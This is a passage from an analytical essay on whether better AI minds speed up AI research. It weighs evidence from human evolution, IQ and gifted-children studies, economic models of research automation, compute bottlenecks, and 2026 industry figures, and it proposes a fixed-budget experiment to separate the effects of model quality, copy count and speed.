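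In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in writing. Yudkowsky agreed that the path should look somewhat different when designers aim for general ability, but he thought the human case is still evidence about which minds are possible. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced a brain that could later design a nuclear reactor, and relatively few genes separate that brain from a chimpanzee's. He concluded that some small changes must improve a mind in many fields at once, and that AI developers could come across one too, whatever they were aiming at.

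Christiano answered that he expects AI to take over AI research when it does the work about as fast as people do, since it would have taken over earlier if it were faster. At first it might double the pace of progress, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that. By the same reasoning, he thinks culture overtook genetic evolution when the two were about equally fast. Yudkowsky asked exactly when in hominid history that had happened, but the evolutionary record is too poor to show this. He also doubted that anyone could measure the pace of real progress in AI.

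### Could designers miss what natural selection missed?

Christiano's reply depends on two claims: that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and that AI developers will not overlook comparable changes. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, put the probability of the first at roughly 50 percent and the second at roughly 30 percent. If the claims are independent, these estimates imply a 15 percent chance that both are true.

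Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. The skills that culture requires may be of little use until an animal is already clever and sociable (40 percent likely, in his estimate), natural selection may not have favoured those skills directly (45 percent), or they may be too complex for these animals to evolve (15 percent). Only the second explanation fits Christiano's reply well.

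The first explanation would produce a jump even under constant selection, because slightly better copying can have a large effect, as in Henrich's model. If an animal copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill passes through about ten animals on average before one gets it wrong. At 95 percent, it passes through about twenty. Designers who aimed at culture from the beginning would still see little benefit for a long time and then a large one.

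As an example of an oversight, Ngo points out that AI researchers largely abandoned neural networks for years after a critical book in 1969, although these networks later became the basis of modern AI. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have guessed how much it could do for apes. But developers have an advantage over evolution because they can study the human example.

Pope makes a different objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. For most of evolution, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, and genes passed on little information. Culture let people keep what earlier generations had learned, so abilities began to accumulate. AI developers already keep what their systems learn, so they can't make a similar gain by ending that loss. If Pope is right, the human jump came largely from ending the loss, and an estimate of the return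 to better individual minds based on that jump would be too high.

### Whether better brains pay off early or late

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject with an example about speed. Cheetahs evolved to run fast, while hominids evolved larger brains and remained slow. Much later, people built cars that outran every cheetah. Anyone investing only in fast animals would have ignored hominids until almost the end. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence may likewise bring little practical return until there is a great deal of it. Investors would then fund narrower machines, and the important one could come from a neglected part of the field.

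Christiano thinks better brains bring benefits much earlier. He argues that human bodies are very good, though not the best at everything, and that people control them exceptionally well. He expects that an elephant with a human brain adapted to its body would beat an ordinary elephant without using tools. Yudkowsky found this strange and suspected it might explain much of their disagreement.

Nobody can run the elephant experiment, but the energy that brains use gives Christiano some support. Natural selection could not have enlarged hominid brains for millions of years in preparation for cars. In every generation, the benefits of the extra tissue had to outweigh the energy it used. But the early benefits may have been food and mates rather than better technology, so we can infer little from them about whether a half-developed general intelligence would help an engineer.

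### The long wait after modern brains appeared

Larger brains did not quickly produce economic growth. Human brains had reached their present size and shape by 35,000 years ago at the latest, more than 20,000 years before farming. If better brains were enough to cause rapid progress, it should have begun much sooner.

The delay does not show that γ is low. In Jones's equation, progress also depends on how many people there are and what they already know. Just before farming began, about 4 million people were alive, roughly one for every 2,000 of the more than eight billion alive today. If λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, is 0.75, that difference alone would have made their progress about 300 times slower, even if they had had today's books and laboratories. Climate may also have held them back, since farming began in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end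 of the last Ice Age.

The delay does show that one brain of human quality, or a few thousand of them, could not quickly develop advanced technology from nothing. Unlike those early people, an artificial researcher could start with everything that eight billion people and their ancestors have written down.

### Brain size and test scores among people

Comparisons between people avoid some of these problems, since people can all speak, go to school and use the same libraries. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) combined 194 samples, totaling more than 26,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, lower than the 0.3 that Yudkowsky used. They also found that researchers had tended to publish stronger results and that estimates had fallen over time.

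A correlation of 0.24 means that brain size accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in test scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation (about 130 cubic centimetres) larger than average would score 3.6 IQ points higher on average.

Part of the link between brain size and test scores could come from childhood conditions, since good food and freedom from disease both help brains grow and raise scores. James Lee and colleagues (2019) compared siblings, who grow up in similar conditions. In brain scans of about 1,000 people, the sibling with the larger brain still tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correction for measurement error. Larger brains therefore probably help a little.

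Some people achieve far more than others without a much larger brain. Yudkowsky's example is John von Neumann, who did important work in mathematics, physics and computing. Many of his brilliant colleagues thought he was cleverer than they were. Nobody suggests his brain was twice the normal size, but he discovered much more than twice as much as an average scientist. This is some evidence for large returns to design, or to whatever else made von Neumann unusual, and against the idea that every gain in thinking needs much more hardware.

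### Gifted children and later discoveries

A few extraordinary people might just have been lucky, so better evidence comes from identifying able people in advance and seeing what they go on to do. The psychologist Julian Stanley did this in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which he began in 1971. He gave twelve- and thirteen-year-olds the SAT, an American test for university applicants several years older, and his successors have followed the high scorers ever since.

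Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2013) reported on 320 people who scored among the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13. By age 38, 44 percent of them had doctorates, compared with about 2 percent of all Americans. In a larger group of 1,650 people from the top 1 percent in mathematics, the same psychologists (2014) counted 681 patents and 7,572 refereed articles about forty years after the first tests.

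These figures could simply mean that universities reward high scores. Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) therefore compared people with the same level of degree, in a sample of 1,586 from the top 1 percent. Among both those with doctorates and those with lesser degrees, people who had scored higher at thirteen were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication by middle age. Greater ability continued to help in science even within the top 1 percent.

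Mathematics offers an even clearer case, because teenagers from many countries sit the same extremely hard problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed about 4,700 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematical publications and 4.5 percent more citations. If those percentages compound, someone who scored 20 points more would later publish about 1.7 times as much and receive about 2.4 times as many citations, even though everyone in the group was already exceptional. Higher scorers were more likely to become mathematicians, and among those who did, higher scorers were also more productive.

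The best data on invention come from Finland, where nearly all men take cognitive tests during military service. Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues (2017) linked the results for several hundred thousand men to their patents and their parents' incomes in *The Social Origins of Inventors*. They could not explain most of the variation in who became an inventor, but test scores accounted for about two thirds of the part they could explain. Scores mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer. They also predicted which of two brothers close in age would invent something, so family background cannot be the whole explanation.

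### What else could explain the results

Opportunity also matters a great deal. A chart from the Olympiad study, reproduced by the American Economic Association, shows that participants from rich countries are generally more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than equally high scorers from poorer ones. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that participants from low-income countries published 34 percent less than equally talented people from rich countries. By their figures, that gap is as large as the one associated with a difference of 16 Olympiad points.

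High scores can also create opportunities. A teenager with a gold medal gets better teachers, a place at a better university and more encouragement, any of which might raise later output even if the medalist's ability contributed nothing. Olympiad scores also reflect years of practice and a love of mathematics. The comparison of Finnish brothers removes many differences between families, but brothers can still have different ambitions, health or teachers.

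Selection into professions also complicates comparisons between people. Agarwal and Gaule mention a reported average IQ of about 140 among physicists with doctorates. Fewer than 1 person in 200 scores that high. Physics may require such ability, or universities may select for it with exams that test much the same thing. If the exams are the reason, many people with lower scores might have made good physicists, and we have little evidence about what they would have discovered.

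These confounders probably inflate the measured effect of ability. But the results from schools, Olympiads and conscription tests are consistent enough to make a γ of zero very hard to believe, at least within the human range.

### Private success and added discovery

These studies measure how much credit each person gets, but a forecaster needs to know how much more the world discovers when minds improve. Differences between careers exaggerate that gain for two reasons. If a mathematician proves a theorem in 2010 that someone else would have proved in 2012, she gets credit for the whole theorem, though she brought it forward by only two years. Universities also have a limited number of posts, so an abler candidate who gets one may displace someone who would have done nearly as much.

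Differences between people's records can also understate the returns to intelligence, because other people use a scientist's ideas and little of what they then achieve appears on her own record. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) found that after 112 leading scientists died unexpectedly, their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found that after a leading scientist died, researchers who had never worked with that scientist published about 8 percent more in the same field, often with new ideas. Exceptional people therefore make those around them more productive but may keep others out of their field. Neither result shows what would happen if every researcher became more able at the same time, which is closer to what γ describes.

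### Turning differences between people into γ

Even perfect data on added discovery would not give a value for γ without a scale for the quality of minds. An IQ score only shows where someone ranks among other people. An IQ of 130 means two standard deviations above average, not 1.3 times the average intelligence.

Suppose that people two standard deviations above average make three times as many discoveries as average people. Someone who calls their minds 1.3 times as good will get a γ of 4.2, and someone who calls them twice as good will get 1.6. The data are the same, so the two values differ only because of how "as good" is defined.

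Working directly in standard deviations avoids the scale. In this example, each standard deviation multiplies discoveries by about 1.7, so a machine ten standard deviations above the human average would discover about 240 times as much as an average person. But nobody has ever been that far above average, and the estimate depends on a pattern among living people holding far outside the observed range.

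Such an extrapolation fails badly for chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of ours, or some 7.5 human standard deviations below the human average. At 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation, a person with a brain that small should lose only 27 points, leaving an IQ of 73. People with that IQ can talk, tell stories and usually hold a job, none of which a chimpanzee can do. The small effect of brain size among people does not capture the difference between species, because people all share nearly the same brain design.

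The same problem arises in the other direction. Everyone in the studies of gifted children had neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second and a working memory that holds a few items. The most able child in Stanley's study probably differed less from the average one than either would from a machine that ran a thousand times faster or held a million items in working memory.

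## What AI research shows now that minds are being redesigned

Unlike the human brains behind past economic growth, AI systems change in design from one year to the next. In the equation for ideas, q no longer has to equal 1, so γ, the return to better minds, should affect what AI systems discover. This effect is hard to isolate because, over the same years, developers also made their systems cheaper to run, ran many more copies and bought more chips. Most recent models of AI research do not help, because they describe what Ord calls a labour explosion and leave out growth in intelligence.

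### Work that extra copies cannot do

Tadepalli argues that sometimes no number of novices can replace a leading researcher. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and an AI either can or cannot do each one. Extra copies of the AI help only with the tasks it can do. If a thousand novices can write code but none can choose a promising experiment, adding another thousand will produce more code but no better choice of experiments.

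The tasks cannot easily replace one another, so the novices achieve nothing at all unless somebody else does the remaining tasks. If human researchers do them, total research still has a ceiling, however many copies of the AI there are:

most research possible = L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α (alpha) is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the whole economy.

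| Share of research tasks AI can do | Ceiling on research with σ at 0.61, compared with people alone | Ceiling with σ at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 6 times | 2.7 times |
| 75 percent | 35 times | 7 times |
| 90 percent | 370 times | 27 times |

Tadepalli then asks when AI progress would keep accelerating even if computing power and the number of human researchers stayed the same. Both efficiency and capability have to improve fast enough. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of tasks it can do at all, which sets the ceiling. Each doubling of the total research done so far must more than double both the efficiency and the ceiling.

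If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, the number of artificial researchers grows rapidly, but they spend more of their time waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. In the opposite case, a fixed amount of computing has to cover more and more tasks, so the artificial workforce grows too slowly to keep up as ideas get harder to find.

### Are both conditions met?

Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency by comparing how fast AI became cheaper to run at a given level of performance with how fast the staff of leading AI companies grew. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07, so each doubling of research made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the condition requires.

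Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

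| | Estimate | 95 percent interval | Share of simulated draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 percent |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 percent |

To see how the uncertainties combine, he drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges in the published evidence. In 49 percent of the draws, both returns were above 1, making progress self-reinforcing. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the data are too poor to support such an estimate.

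Efficiency is the more likely obstacle because it had the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of draws. Published estimates of how fast it improves range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

Little data supports the estimate of 3.45 for capability returns. METR has measured the length of only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, and Tadepalli used those 15 to estimate how much long work there is. If he had included every task longer than one hour, the estimate would have been about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

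Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing that experiments need. It also reserves some tasks for people forever, so it cannot describe fully automated research. The most important omission for the fixed-brain argument is that the model doesn't represent superhuman ability separately. In the model, doing a task better than the best human is treated as doing it at a lower cost. Within each task, one brilliant researcher is again worth some number of adequate ones. Tadepalli considers this assumption more reasonable for single tasks than for research as a whole. But it means that his capability returns measure how fast AI learns to do what people can do, so they are not an estimate of γ for minds better than ours.

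### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Testing an idea for a better way to train AI usually requires expensive chips. A growing population of AI researchers could speed up progress with existing chips if clever planning can make up for the shortage. Otherwise, the researchers will end up waiting for chips to run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute computing and researchers for each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, which suggests that the two are easy to substitute. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, and any value above 1 means that labour can make up for missing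 computing.

But the companies' best models also grew much larger, so a full-scale experiment used more computing each year. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of full-scale experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

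The 27 observations are not enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. When they calculated computing prices differently, their higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line.

They also treat all research labour as equally good. Better researchers might need fewer experiments, or learn from a small experiment what others could learn only from a large one. Whitfill and Wu's equation includes a term for how small experiments can be and still give reliable conclusions. A company that can rely on experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better than people at learning from small experiments. If it were better, the same chips would support more experiments. A shortage of chips might therefore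 hold back a million ordinary researchers much more than a few exceptional ones.

### How long each improvement takes

Even a very intelligent AI has to wait for its successor to finish training. Ord calls the time one loop of self-improvement takes its generation time. It might be decades for a new way of making chips, months for a better method of initial training, and seconds for a change to the program that directs an AI's work. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too.

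If generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, growth becomes infinite on a fixed date, even if each generation adds only the same small amount.

Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a minimum instead, which would rule this out. Suppose that each generation of AI is 1.5 times as capable as the last, on some scale, and takes six months to build. Capability then grows 2.25-fold a year. If automation gradually cuts the generation time to one month, annual growth climbs to about 130-fold. Once the generation time stops falling, growth stays at that rate until improvements run out and capability levels off.

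Progress could still be rapid and dangerous. Ord notes that if automation made AI research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. But the generation time limits how quickly better minds can help make still better ones. If every training run takes three months, that loop allows at most four rounds of improvement a year, however intelligent the models are.

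### Why the choice of score matters

The 1.5 in that example depends on the scale used to score intelligence, much as the progress of chess programs looks steady in Elo ratings and exponential in playing strength. A score can even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening, as Ord shows with the average time a machine works before it makes a mistake. If the machine's success rate rises from 99 percent to 99.9 percent and then to 100 percent, that time goes to infinity, although the machine has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

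An infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean that an AI could reliably complete tasks of the kind METR sets, at any length. The AI might still lack creativity or learn poorly from a few examples. Tadepalli's capability returns depend on this measure, so they could rise far above 1 while AI still could not do important parts of research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid part of the scoring problem by combining two measurements. They score models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many different tests. They estimate how many points AI gains from more efficient training methods and ask how much each point would have to raise research productivity for progress to sustain itself. Doubling every score on the index would halve what each point adds to research productivity,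 but the same improvement in training would bring twice as many points, so the result would not change.

By their estimates, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and doubling research effort roughly doubles that efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, the company's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, a return of about 9 percent per point. A return of 15 percent would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that progress was not yet sustaining itself. They also think the return per point has been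 rising. If so, the average over the whole period understates the latest return.

This comes closer than anything in the growth record to measuring what better minds add, but it still combines the effect of better AI with the effect of more AI. Companies were running far more of it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of the 9 percent may therefore come from extra copies.

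### How many copies is a better model worth?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate roughly how many extra copies of a model would match a gain in its capability. They treat the effective amount of AI labour as the computing used to run a model, multiplied by its capability raised to a power. A 2023 study of how far extra computing during use can make up for less computing in training implies a power of 0.15 to 0.3. With that range, one more point on the index is equivalent to 16 to 35 percent more copies. A 16-point difference would make one copy of the newer model equivalent to between 11 and about 120 copies of the older one.

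This power corresponds to γ/λ in the equation for ideas, a ratio that could not be estimated from past growth. But the estimate is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues obtained it by dividing one study's result by another's, and the two studies covered different tasks and generations of models. It is also based on test scores, which may be only weakly related to discoveries. Finally, it assumes that enough copies of a weak model can always match a strong one, which Tadepalli denies.

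In the model, a more capable AI speeds up research only in proportion to the share of companies' research spending that goes on running AI. At the same exchange rate and a power of 0.3, that share would have to be about half before one point added 15 percent. If the power is 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share, but think it is probably still low.

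### What AI researchers have done so far

Public tests show what a model can do, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI speeds up its own development. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. To make the estimate, Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and relied on ratings from its own models. It published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks Claude led.

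The rise is very steep, but leading a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily make research a quarter faster. Because of the weak-link problem, the remaining work can become the limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review of that code became the bottleneck.

Another of Anthropic's figures is better evidence about quality. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared decisions that people and Claude made in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. This suggests better judgement as well as cheaper labour, but it doesn't show how much more a laboratory discovers when its decisions improve.

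*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI and human researchers on the same problems. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, such as deceiving or flattering users. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. They kept trying for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

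For seven of the ten problems, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and together they produced only about four per problem, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. Even if human and AI ideas were equally good on average and varied equally, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations, so the AI's success could come mostly from the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, for much the same reason.

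In the same study, agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, and agents that tried a wider range of ideas did not improve faster. Persistent testing may have mattered more than inspiration. Such testing works well when a program can score each attempt in minutes, but no such program exists for most scientific questions.

AI does worse on research that people have to judge. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) gave AI models tasks from their organisation, Epoch AI, such as planning research projects, and graded the results as they would human work. The best two models scored 65 percent on average. In a second round in November 2026, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their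 first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on these tasks than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A point on the index therefore does not represent a fixed amount of research ability, which weakens any threshold expressed in points. The gap also fits Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. AI might become much better at improving its own training, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at other kinds of research.

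### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most spectacular result, and one of the hardest to interpret, is OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

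Together the agents worked for 880,000 hours, or about 440 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Much of that effort may have gone into repeating one another's work. If λ is 0.75, 10,000 agents make progress about 1,000 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed 88,000 hours to make the same progress, which is ten years without a break or 44 years at normal working hours.

Many mathematicians had spent large parts of their careers on the problem without solving it, so the agents probably had some advantage besides their number. It could have been speed, since a program can work through a long chain of steps much faster than a person, or quality, if the agents had ideas that people or weaker models would not have had. They may also have benefited from other people's knowledge. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished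 work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

The proof shows that AI can now make first-rate discoveries, but it is consistent with very different values of γ. The quality of each agent mattered a great deal if a hundred agents could have found the proof just as well, but much less if the previous year's model could have found it with 20,000 agents.

### An experiment to separate number, speed and quality

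Researchers could find out by fixing the total amount of computing and varying how they spend it. Suppose that an hour of a newer model uses four times as much computing as an hour of an older one. With a budget of 1,200 units, they could assign the same research problems to four groups:

| Model | Copies | Hours each | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Older | 10 | 120 | 1,200 |
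| Newer | 25 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Newer | 10 | 30 | 1,200 |

Comparing the two groups that use the older model would show whether many copies working briefly achieve more than a few working for a long time. Comparing 100 older copies with 25 newer ones would show whether it is better to use the same computing, over the same 12 hours, for more copies or for a better model. The researchers could measure the effect of speed separately by running one model on faster and slower hardware, with the same number of copies and the same total thinking.

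They could then drop the fixed budget and keep adding older copies until they matched the newer model's results. If 25 newer copies did as well as 200 older ones, each newer copy would be worth eight older ones on that kind of problem. If adding older copies stopped helping before they caught up, Tadepalli would be right that some work is beyond any number of weaker researchers.

Every group would need the same literature, tools and separate allowance of chips for experiments. The problems would have to be new, so that no model had seen the answers in training. Ideally both models would have learned from the same data, because otherwise the newer one might succeed by knowing more rather than thinking better. The budget should also include a share of the computing used to train each model, or the comparison will understate how much computing the better model requires.

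Cunningham and colleagues propose related experiments in which AI companies would randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing for experiments. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as many researchers, twice the computing, or both. They also propose randomised trials to measure what more capable models add to productivity. Chen and colleagues' set-up has most of what a fixed-budget version of these trials needs, including equal training budgets, automatic scoring and hidden tests. Researchers could rerun it with a series of older and newer models in place of Claude Opus 4.8.

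Repeating the experiment with each new release would show whether the number of older copies needed to match one newer copy was rising or falling. The experiment would have to cover several kinds of research, because that number may be different for writing faster code than for choosing what to investigate.
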